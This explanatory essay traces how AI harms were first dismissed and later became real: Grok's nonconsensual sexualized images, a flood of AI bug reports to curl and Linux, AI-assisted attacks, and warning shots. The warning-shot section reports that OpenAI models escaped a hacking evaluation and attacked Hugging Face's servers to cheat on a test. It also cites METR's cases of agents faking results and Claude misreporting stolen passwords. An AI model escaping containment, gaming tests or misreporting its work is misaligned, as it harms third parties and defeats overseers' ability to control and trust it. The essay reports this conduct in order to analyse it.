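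In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X (formerly Twitter). One post got more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X removed it. The images spread quickly even though many of them showed her at a football stadium, in scenes that few viewers can have taken for real photographs.

### The Grok images

On December 31, 2025, Elon Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, made by Grok, his company xAI's chatbot. Other users were already asking Grok to undress women and children in real photos, and Grok posted the results publicly on X. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted 4.4 million Grok images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualized images of women. At that rate, Grok posted about as many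 sexualized images every five hours as the 43,000 videos MrDeepfakes hosted at its peak in 2023.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate checked a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated a total of three million sexualized images, using a definition that included swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, which it scaled up to about 23,000. Because that estimate is based on so few images, the true figure could easily be a fifth higher or lower. A picture of a child in swimwear doesn't necessarily meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, though some commentators use that term for all 23,000. Neither estimate shows how many of the adults had agreed to the edits.

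X limited Grok's image-making to paying users on January 8. A week later it said nobody could use Grok's public account to put real people in revealing clothes, but Grok's app and website still made sexual images in private.

The crude fakes of 2017 are hard to blame for any of this. X had known about sexual deepfakes for eight years and had banned them for nearly as long. Yet none of its three annual risk reports to the European Union (EU) assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item", according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

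### Reasons for waiting

Some officials treated fakes as less harmful. In 2014, when the British government was drafting its law against revenge porn, the justice minister Lord Faulks told Parliament that a doctored image could be distressing but could not do as much harm as a real one. The law excluded images that were sexual only because someone had altered them. It would have excluded even a perfect fake, so the reasoning did not depend on fakes being crude. American privacy law had a similar gap. Emma Grey Ellis pointed out in Wired in January 2018 that a victim could hardly sue over the exposure of her private life when the body in the video was someone else's.

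Free speech was a more serious objection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in February 2018 that existing laws on extortion, harassment and defamation already covered the worst uses. That year, film studios opposed a New York bill on digital copies of performers, including pornographic ones, because they feared it would restrict films about real people. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that in 2002 the Supreme Court protected even wholly synthetic sexual images of children, unless they were obscene or showed an identifiable child. But by the end of 2020, the highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota had upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, so a carefully written law on fakes had a fair chance of surviving a constitutional challenge.

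A badly written law may not provide a defense. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for Musk or the apps but thinks the law is far too broad and pretty clearly unconstitutional.

The evidence that officials ignored sexual deepfakes because of who the victims were is indirect, since officials don't write down such a motive. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, the target of a pornographic deepfake in 2018, wrote that police officers smirked as they watched the video in front of her and at first refused to register her complaint. Texas criminalized deceptive election deepfakes in 2019 but sexual ones only in 2023. Virginia, however, outlawed sexual deepfakes in 2019, so not all legislators protected politicians first.

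The targets are still overwhelmingly women. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined requests on Civitai, a site where users share image models and offer rewards for ones they want. It found 289 requests for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men, though most of the requests did not openly ask for sexual content.

Jurisdiction also caused delays. Italian police alerted American investigators to CFAKE.com, a site with hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes of famous women. The Americans shared evidence with France, where police arrested a man in June 2026. Regulators can also lack authority over a known company. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X over the chatbot Grok in January 2026, but MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that the law did not let Ofcom include xAI,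 which makes Grok.

### The Take It Down Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024, after Berry and other teenagers had spoken publicly about what happened to them. Beck writes that Senator Cory Booker briefly held it up over vague language and the breadth of its penalties, but relented under public pressure. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or fake. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher either intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. The act does not make it a crime to create or possess a fake of an adult.

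Platforms' duties began a year later, on May 19, 2026. A platform must now remove an intimate image, along with any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). The request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement that the victim did not consent, and contact details, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Because the duty covers only identical copies, a victim may have to report the image again if someone crops it.

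The act would have done little about the Grok images in January. The removal duty did not take effect for another four months, and the act covers nudity and sexual acts, while many of the images showed women in bikinis.

### Enforcement so far

The first person convicted under the act was James Strahler of Ohio, who pleaded guilty on April 7, 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). He had sent former girlfriends AI-generated videos of themselves having sex, in one case with the woman's own father, and sent fakes to their mothers and coworkers. He threatened to spread the fakes unless the women sent him real nudes. One of the women could tell the images were fake because they looked glossy and mismatched and the body was not hers, but even this partly crude incident did terrible damage.

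A judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Most of that sentence must be for his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children, because the Take It Down Act's penalties are much lower. Prosecutors have charged at least two more men under the act. One had a page on an adult site with at least 2.1 million visits. In June 2026 the government seized CFAKE.com, in what the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes as the first domain seizure under the act.

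There has been less enforcement against platforms. The FTC, which enforces their duties, opened a complaint website in May and wrote to 12 nudify sites. The letters, which were not formal findings, warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) gave victims instructions for reporting platforms that ignore their removal requests. The agency does not appear to have sued any platform under the act by early December.

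Regulators in Europe had not finished either. Ofcom's case against X was still open in October, with no provisional finding, according to its update *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). That month, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited findings reported by Reuters that Grok still made sexualized images of people after users said the subjects had not consented. The European Commission's case was also unresolved in December, when an EU ban on nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle questions the value of new rules when regulators have not yet enforced existing ones.

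### Whether the laws reduced the harm

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether the coming American law changed behavior. The House passed the bill on April 28, 2025, and MrDeepfakes shut down a week later, after a service provider cut it off. The researchers followed three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate how much deepfake posting there would have been without the bill or the shutdown, they combined the activity in each site's ordinary pornography sections to match its deepfake section as closely as possible before the shutdown.

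Actual posting stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites. This is good evidence that users moved elsewhere, but it doesn't show that total posting stayed the same, because the comparison excludes the posts lost when MrDeepfakes closed. Better image generators could also have increased deepfake posting without affecting the other sections. The study ended before platforms had any duty to remove images.

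*It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes some forum members who had read the act and knew that it covers only platforms and people who share images. Those who requested fakes or taught others how to make them carried on.

South Korea acted much earlier, as the table shows.

| | Sharing a sexual deepfake becomes a crime | Making one becomes a crime | Platforms must act against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | June 2020 | June 2020 if meant for distribution, October 2024 otherwise | December 2020 |
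| Britain | January 2024 | February 2026 | March 2025 |
| United States (federal law, adult victims) | May 2025 | Not a crime | May 2026 |

The problem grew despite the early law. South Korean police recorded 156 cases in 2021, 180 in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. In August 2024, journalists exposed Telegram chat rooms where users traded fakes of classmates, teachers and relatives, often sorted by school. About 80% of the suspects police caught that year were teenagers.

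Part of the jump in 2024 probably came from victims who reported crimes because of the news. The law may also have prevented some cases, but it had large gaps. Prosecutors had to prove that the maker meant to distribute the fake, and it was legal to possess or watch one. Telegram, where much of the trade took place, had long ignored requests from Korean police. South Korea had passed the law early but did not make it work until after serious harm. Parliament closed both legal gaps within weeks of the scandal, and Telegram began to hand over suspects' data that autumn.

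### Low quality or someone else's problem

Crude fakes don't explain most of the delay in the United States, because Congress didn't act much sooner on real images, which have no quality problem. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that 48 states had laws on intimate image abuse by 2023, but a federal bill to criminalize sharing such images failed again that year. Congress finally outlawed the publication of real and fake images in the same act. The fact that the images were fake does explain some of the delay. Victims of real images have been able to sue in federal court since 2022, but a bill to give deepfake victims a similar right passed the Senate in 2024 and died in the House.

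An experiment on X suggests that platforms act on reports when ignoring them could cost money. In 2024, Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people. They reported 25 as copyright violations, and X removed all of them within 25 hours. They reported the other 25, which were equally realistic, as nonconsensual nudity, and X removed none within three weeks. A platform that ignores a copyright notice can become liable for damages, but at that time it risked almost nothing by ignoring a report of nonconsensual nudity.

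It is harder to tell how much the identity of the victims mattered. Congress acted after schoolgirls and Taylor Swift had become victims, but by then the tools were also far easier to use and the number of victims had grown. Congress could have been responding to who the victims were or to how widespread the abuse had become.

Complacency describes Lord Faulks's reasoning better than the platforms' conduct. The platforms could have acted early and had announced bans, but they had little to gain from enforcing them. Companies have moved faster when another business could hurt them. MrDeepfakes stayed online through seven years of bad publicity and closed when it lost a supplier. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over the sexualized images.

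The Take It Down Act now gives platforms a financial reason too. A platform that ignores 1,000 valid removal requests could owe up to $53 million, if the FTC pursues it. But victims still have to find and report the images, and the act doesn't require the makers of image generators to prevent them. In July 2026 the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to impose such a duty on xAI by ordering it to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

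## Software security: junk bug reports, real ones and AI-assisted attacks

Large websites had the money and staff to act on sexual deepfakes but little to gain from doing so. Many people who maintain free software are volunteers with few resources, but they had a strong reason to act on junk bug reports, which took up their own free time, and they could change their rules quickly. Daniel Stenberg also blogged about the reports curl received, from the first junk ones to the later good ones, which left an unusually clear record of a dismissed capability becoming real within about two years. Attackers' use of AI changed over much the same period, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

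### How junk reports wore down curl

curl is open source, which means that anyone can read its code and look for flaws. From April 2019, the project paid people who found them. The rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*. By early 2024, curl had received 415 reports. Stenberg's team confirmed 64 of them as vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use), and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The rubbish was usually easy to recognize and discard.

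Bad reports took longer to reject because chatbots made them look better. One from December 2023 was neat and fluent and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the relevant code three times without finding the alleged flaw, and closed the report that afternoon after the sender answered his questions with more made-up claims. A report from May 2025 included output from a fake debugging session, describing a function that didn't exist. Stenberg and others call such material slop, meaning low-quality AI output produced in bulk.

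By July 2025, about 20% of the year's security reports to curl were AI slop and only about 5% had turned out to be real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Each report took three or four people at least half an hour, and sometimes up to three hours. Some members of the seven-person security team might have only three hours a week for curl. The AI slop was crude in content, but it took much more work to detect than a robotic phone call.

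That May, Stenberg announced that curl would ask everyone who sent a report whether they had used AI, and would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. He wrote that curl had still not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help". The programmer Simon Willison reposted the announcement on his blog and dates it May 6 (Willison, 2025).

He was right until August 11, 97 days later, when Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to look for flaws, reported a real vulnerability in curl.

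### The useful bugs of September 2025

In September, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent Stenberg a list of more than 200 suspected problems, found mostly with the AI tool ZeroPath. The list surprised Stenberg because curl's developers already ran half a dozen conventional checking programs and dealt with everything those flagged. The team made about 50 fixes from the first list. One of the bugs had been visible in the code for over a decade. Rogers sent two more lists, Stanislav Fort of the company Aisle sent others, and the total soon passed 400.

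Unlike the old tools, the new ones could detect when code did not match the programmer's comment or broke the published rules of a protocol. They could also check versions of curl for systems on which the team could not run its usual programs.

Stenberg accepted this evidence quickly, even though he was still receiving slop reports. Stenberg (2025), in *Daniel's week*, counted six reports in one week of December, two of them clearly slop, but AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities that curl was about to publish. He had started trying AI reviews of his own code, and by February 2026 AI tools had helped him find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed.

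### After the bounty

At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for bug reports. The bounty had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities at a cost of just over $100,000, but gentler measures had not stopped the junk reports. Asking people whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, Brockmeier writes, and then people stopped admitting to it. Public ridicule helped a little, but banned senders could open new accounts the next day.

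It is unclear how much ending the bounty helped. On February 4, Stenberg thought it might make little difference. Within weeks he wrote that the flood had largely dried up, but he had also moved reporting from HackerOne, a platform for bug bounties, to GitHub, where curl's code is kept. GitHub's system suited the team badly, so on March 1 curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. The reports that came in after that were much better:

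| Period | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to early 2024 | 415 in total | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| March and April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| A single batch from Anthropic, November 2026 | 45 | 11% |

The team received twice as many reports and confirmed three times as large a share of them, so it had about six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix. For much of 2026, about another 43% of reports described genuine bugs that posed no security risk, according to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. In total, nearly 60% of reports described a real problem, up from 34% before 2024.

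Ending the rewards may have driven away people who wanted quick money, but it can't explain why the remaining reports were so good. People from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. One of those projects was the Linux kernel, whose maintainers don't pay for reports.

Even Stenberg underestimated how many vulnerabilities would turn up in curl. In April 2026 he thought the project might publish close to 50 that year, and in May he raised this to at least 60. By November the team had confirmed 81. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk that drew on September data, Stenberg (2026) said that the rate of slop had stayed low and that new findings tended to be less serious. He said AI was good at finding bugs but still weak at judging which of them mattered for security.

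### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers and every Android phone. In 2025, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, posted a mock counter showing zero days since an AI-found security bug had turned out to be false. He wondered why people thought a language model could do better than a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run.

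By March 2026 he had changed his mind. He told Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight*, that the slop had been "kind of funny" and didn't really worry the kernel team. Real reports had started to arrive about a month before the interview, and he didn't know why. He clearly admitted that the junk reports had left him relaxed, but he changed his view within weeks of the evidence changing, so he was not complacent.

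Willy Tarreau, who also works on kernel security, said the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, most of them correct (quoted in Willison, 2026). The team had to bring in more maintainers, but that was not enough. In May, Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", largely because different people using the same tools kept reporting the same flaws (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*).

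The number of cataloged vulnerabilities per kernel release rose from about 500 to more than 1,500 in version 7.2, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). This increase overstates the danger. Kroah-Hartman had said in 2025 that getting an entry in the public catalog was trivial and that the kernel team was already adding 13 a day. Most of the new entries are low priority or affect obsolete code. The maintainers removed dozens by deleting old drivers and the code for ISDN, an outdated telephone standard, which is much quicker than fixing each flaw.

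### Where slop remains

Open-source projects still receive slop. In a 2026 Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, maintainers of projects with over 50 contributors estimated that nearly one in three of the code changes they received was low-quality or AI-generated. The figure for projects of all sizes was about a quarter (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

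The survey is compatible with Stenberg's account because it covers proposed code changes, not security reports. The phrase "low-quality or AI-generated" also includes good code written with AI. Curl has had little trouble with bad code changes because each one must pass about 200 automated checks before a person looks at it. No comparable set of checks can show whether a security report is true.

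Ghostty banned AI-generated code, and tldraw began to reject all code from outsiders automatically, according to InfoQ's *AI "Vibe Coding" Threatens Open Source as Maintainers Face Crisis* (2026). Turning away code changes does little harm if all a project misses is a new feature. Refusing to read security reports is far riskier, because an attacker can use the same tools to find the flaws those reports describe.

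### People who went on believing in the slop

Many people still tell Stenberg to do that. He replied in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, October 2026) that almost all the made-up reports had stopped in the spring. Curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent. He argued that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI had found them would make curl's users less safe.

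Some of Stenberg's critics seem to object to AI on ethical grounds and would presumably object to a perfect report too. Others seem to think the reports are still invented, more than six months after that stopped being true. Only the second group might be complacent, and the only evidence that it is large is Stenberg's impression. Their mistake has done little harm so far, because curl's team fixes the flaws whatever these critics believe. The same mistake would be much more serious if made by someone who maintains software or sets a security budget.

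In February 2026, a commenter on Brockmeier's article predicted that AI-driven reports would slow down once the novelty wore off or users had to pay what AI really costs, but the volume doubled instead.

Stenberg's own complaints probably helped spread the belief he now has to correct. This resembles the Lemoine effect, except that both his complaints and his later correction were accurate. The maintainers kept up with the change because they had to read every report, and because Stenberg and others were trying the tools on their own code. Other people had heard a funny story about chatbots inventing bugs and had little reason to check whether it was still true.

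### WormGPT and its doubters

The second dismissed capability was AI that helps criminals break into computers. WormGPT was the first well-known product of this kind. Its seller announced it on a hacking forum in March 2023, according to *Hype vs. Reality* by the security company Trend Micro. Several rivals followed, all promising anonymity and no restrictions. Trend Micro suspected that some were just ChatGPT with a prompt to get around its safeguards, sold to gullible customers.

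Criminals were suspicious too. Sophos, another security company, studied several of their forums in 2023 and found only about 100 posts on AI across two of them, compared with about 1,000 on cryptocurrency over the same period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Hesitant About Using Generative AI*. Many forum members thought the people selling these chatbots were trying to scam them. WormGPT's developers had already shut it down by then, ostensibly because the press attention alarmed them, according to Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*.

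Security professionals were no more impressed. Melissa Bischoping, quoted by ReversingLabs, thought an average high schooler could write the same code. In February 2024, OpenAI closed several accounts belonging to state-affiliated hackers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concluded that its models offered them "only limited, incremental capabilities". A year after Sophos' first study of the forums, its *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reported a slight shift, though many criminals were still skeptical.

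These people had examined the tools or watched criminals use them, and they were right about what they saw. WormGPT could write a decent phishing email, but there is little sign that it could do much more. Their evidence didn't cover the next generation of models, so anyone who cited it in 2025 as a reason for calm was relying on outdated findings.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

But in August 2025, eighteen months after OpenAI's finding, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to extort them. Some demands exceeded $500,000. In November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets worldwide and had got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the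 work.

Many security researchers doubted the second report. Anthropic had left out the technical traces that other organizations would need to check whether the same group had attacked them. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, asked why the model gave attackers what they wanted when everyone else got refusals and hallucinations. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models. Anthropic had also acknowledged that Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that turned out not to work and presented public information as a discovery.

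Skeptics rightly noted that nobody outside Anthropic could verify the 80% to 90% figure, but the exact number matters less than they implied. If hackers are limited mainly by their time, the same number of them can carry out twice as many attacks when AI does half the work, five times as many when it does 80%, and ten times as many when it does 90%. Even twice as many attacks would be bad news for a hospital that has so far been too small to be worth a skilled criminal's time.

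The low success rate can also support either conclusion. A security manager could be reassured that most of the 30 targets kept the attackers out, or worried that a model which still invented passwords got into several of them. As with a near miss, the second reading is safer when the attackers' tools are improving.

### The breach in Mexico

In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that an unidentified hacker had used Claude to break into several Mexican government agencies, beginning in December. Gambit Security, the Israeli company that discovered the break-ins, said the hacker had taken about 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the records must include duplicates, businesses or people who have died. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Some of the agencies denied that anyone had got into their systems.

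This case partly answers the skeptics, because the evidence came from outside Anthropic. Gambit is still not an ideal source, since it sells security and benefits from alarm. The known cases probably understate how much attackers use AI, because AI companies can watch their own customers but nobody can watch a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding security flaws that the company would not release it to the public yet. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix their software first. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of its models and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

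Glasswing was an attempt to use the adaptation buffer, and in some places it worked. Unlike OpenAI's earlier staged release of GPT-2, which produced mostly research, it led to repairs. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser after an early version of Mythos found them.

The program did less for curl. Stenberg accepted an offer of access and signed a contract, but after he had waited for weeks, somebody else ran the Mythos scan for him. He got the results on May 6. The results listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's team agreed with only one, of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the hype about Mythos was primarily marketing, though he allowed that it might do better on other projects. He also stressed that all modern AI models had become good at finding flaws.

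Mythos found so little in curl partly because the easier bugs had already been fixed. Over the previous eight to ten months, AI tools from other companies had led to between 200 and 300 fixes.

But Stenberg may have judged the hype too quickly. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new scanner to find curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, a memory error that could in rare circumstances have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The May scan had reported no vulnerabilities of that type, so either the tools had improved a lot in four months or someone had introduced the flaw since then. Curl released the fix 29 days after Tong's report, on October 14.

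The defenders' head start was short. By early September, about five months after Glasswing was announced, people had used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, TechSpot reported.

### Fixing flaws more slowly than AI finds them

In May 2026, curl was getting more than one report a day. If three people spend an hour on each, seven reports a week take 21 hours, but six part-time colleagues with three hours a week each have only 18. Good reports usually take longer, since somebody has to understand the problem, judge how serious it is, write or correct the fix and explain it to users. Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week, and he wrote that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his hours.

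The curl team took all of July off from vulnerability reports. Stenberg called it possibly their best decision in a long while, but he could not say whether attackers had benefited. From October 26, the team asked people to report minor and moderate flaws in public so that more volunteers could help. Stenberg acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix, and said he saw no way to avoid this.

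In November, curl's team received 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner in a single email. The team judged that 41 described real problems, though only five were vulnerabilities. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them later that month.

Finding flaws has become very cheap, but checking them is still expensive. In one of his slides, Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take an engineer 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times the price of the scan, before any fixes. Glasswing had a similar imbalance, offering up to $25 in free AI use for every dollar it donated to open-source security groups. AI can also help with repairs. Kroah-Hartman found that about two-thirds of the patches he got from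 one simple prompt were right, but even those needed work before he could use them.

What curl did during the period of crude AI reports only partly prepared it for the accurate ones that followed. Its measures against slop, such as asking reporters about AI use and banning offenders, didn't help with a flood of accurate reports. AI scans helped a great deal, but curl adopted them because of the good reports of September 2025, not the bad ones. Everyone could have learned from the slop that too few people were reading curl's security reports. More reviewers would have helped with both false and real reports. The kernel project did add some, but only after the real reports arrived.

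Lack of money explains this better than complacency does. Open-source projects were short of staff and funds long before AI, and companies that use their software for free have little reason to start paying. A disaster sometimes brings in money. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, got its first substantial funding after the Heartbleed flaw of 2014 exposed private data across the internet. Stenberg wrote in May that he was jealous of projects whose horrible bugs had brought them attention and full-time engineers.

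During the July break, curl promised to keep providing support to companies that paid for it. This gave any worried company a reason to sign up, but none did, and Stenberg took this to mean that commercial users weren't worried. They may have been right not to worry, since nearly all the flaws found in recent years have been minor, but the team received the high-severity report six weeks after the break ended.

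## What this means for warning people about AI risk

Curl's maintainers could point to a public list of real flaws, but no company signed up for paid support. People who warn of severe harm from AI have less to point to, because the disaster they fear hasn't happened. Some cite smaller incidents instead, such as a robotic scam call or a badly made deepfake. These incidents show that people are trying to misuse AI, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous AI will become, and listeners may conclude that the threat is laughable.

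### Eight conditions for a warning shot

In mid-2026, researchers who want a halt to work on more capable AI listed eight conditions an event would have to meet to persuade people to act in time. It has to be likely, and it has to come early enough that people can still prevent the larger danger. It has to be visceral and sudden, because people get used to slow change, and unexpected, because an event that everyone predicted gives nobody a reason to think again. People have to attribute it to AI and respond with a backlash against further AI development instead of enthusiasm for more. A policy also has to be ready, with people in a position to push for it.

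The researchers applied the conditions to AI-caused pandemics, military uses of AI and attacks on infrastructure, and concluded that an effective warning shot might well never come. A pandemic, for example, would be visceral, but scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and proving that somebody had used AI to design a virus would be harder than tracing its origin.

If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, it would meet all of them only 17% of the time. The real chance of an event working is probably higher, because the conditions aren't fully independent (sudden events also tend to be visceral) and an event may work without meeting every one.

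Small scams meet few of the criteria on this list. Suppose the residents of a town get 300 clumsy voice-clone calls in a year, and four people lose money. The calls come early enough to serve as a warning, and a policy is ready, since banks and families can adopt a call-back rule. But the calls arrive a few at a time, everyone has heard of phone scams, and the victims may never learn that software made the voice. Residents direct any anger at the scammers, and the calls give them no reason to think differently about more capable AI.

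### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an unusually automated cyberattack. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. During an evaluation of their hacking skills, the models had left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

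Nobody wanted the models to attack Hugging Face, so the incident was not misuse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called it a "warning shot" and said the models had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". The attack wasn't crude either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

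OpenAI paused one type of training on models meant for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold and delayed its Astra model. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. It already monitored much of its other work this way, but not these tests.

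OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed models using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue, Axios reported. An OpenAI employee told Booth that inside the company, "related incidents have been happening for a while".

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had also emailed top executives months before the attack, saying that the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) quotes these passages and calls for OpenAI's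 management to be replaced. OpenAI has said it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

If the newspaper's account is right, the executives put the release schedule first, which is a different fault from complacency. The June 27 decision may be a better example of complacency if the staff let the test continue because earlier escapes had done no harm, but their reasons are not public.

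Employees who see the next warning sign may also hesitate to report it. In the fall, OpenAI fired three people who say it punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

### How evaluators and governments responded

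Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They published a 91-page analysis on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers said better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. It wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

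Politicians reacted within days. Six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, and another bill, the Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt a model, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general announced that 15 states wanted answers from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama later sent the company a subpoena. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, told OpenAI that its reply to his questions was insufficient because it had not released the logs he requested.

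No law required OpenAI to disclose the attack. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that an earlier version would have covered this incident and that lobbying had weakened the bill. This threshold excludes most warning shots, which by definition do limited harm.

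The incident meets more of the eight conditions than the scams do:

| Condition | A year of small voice scams | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | Yes |
| Timely | Yes | Probably |
| Visceral | Only for the victims | For some people |
| Sudden | No | Yes |
| Unexpected | No | For the public, less so inside OpenAI |
| Attributed to AI | Often not | Yes |
| Backlash | Against scammers | Some, along with calls for better defenses |
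| Policy ready | Yes, against fraud | Partly |

Reactions to the attack varied widely. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes finding the arguments for extreme danger convincing in 2022 but not doing much about it, because the danger didn't feel real until the attack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the incident implied.

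Even the cause of the attack was harder to identify than the table suggests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first treated the attack mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the cause was how its models had learned to pursue difficult tasks. A company that stopped at the first explanation could reasonably improve its security without changing its training methods.

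### Whether to wait for a disaster

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, has often heard allies say they just have to hope for warning shots. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she objects that hoping for a disaster is callous, and that a disaster would not persuade people who weren't prepared to understand it.

Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it decides this would minimize costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power outage and another a bad software update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and those who still care disagree about what it means. Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know that such an event would signal danger, recognize it quickly when it happens and know what to do next. Advocates therefore have to do the same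 slow work of persuasion whether or not a disaster is coming.

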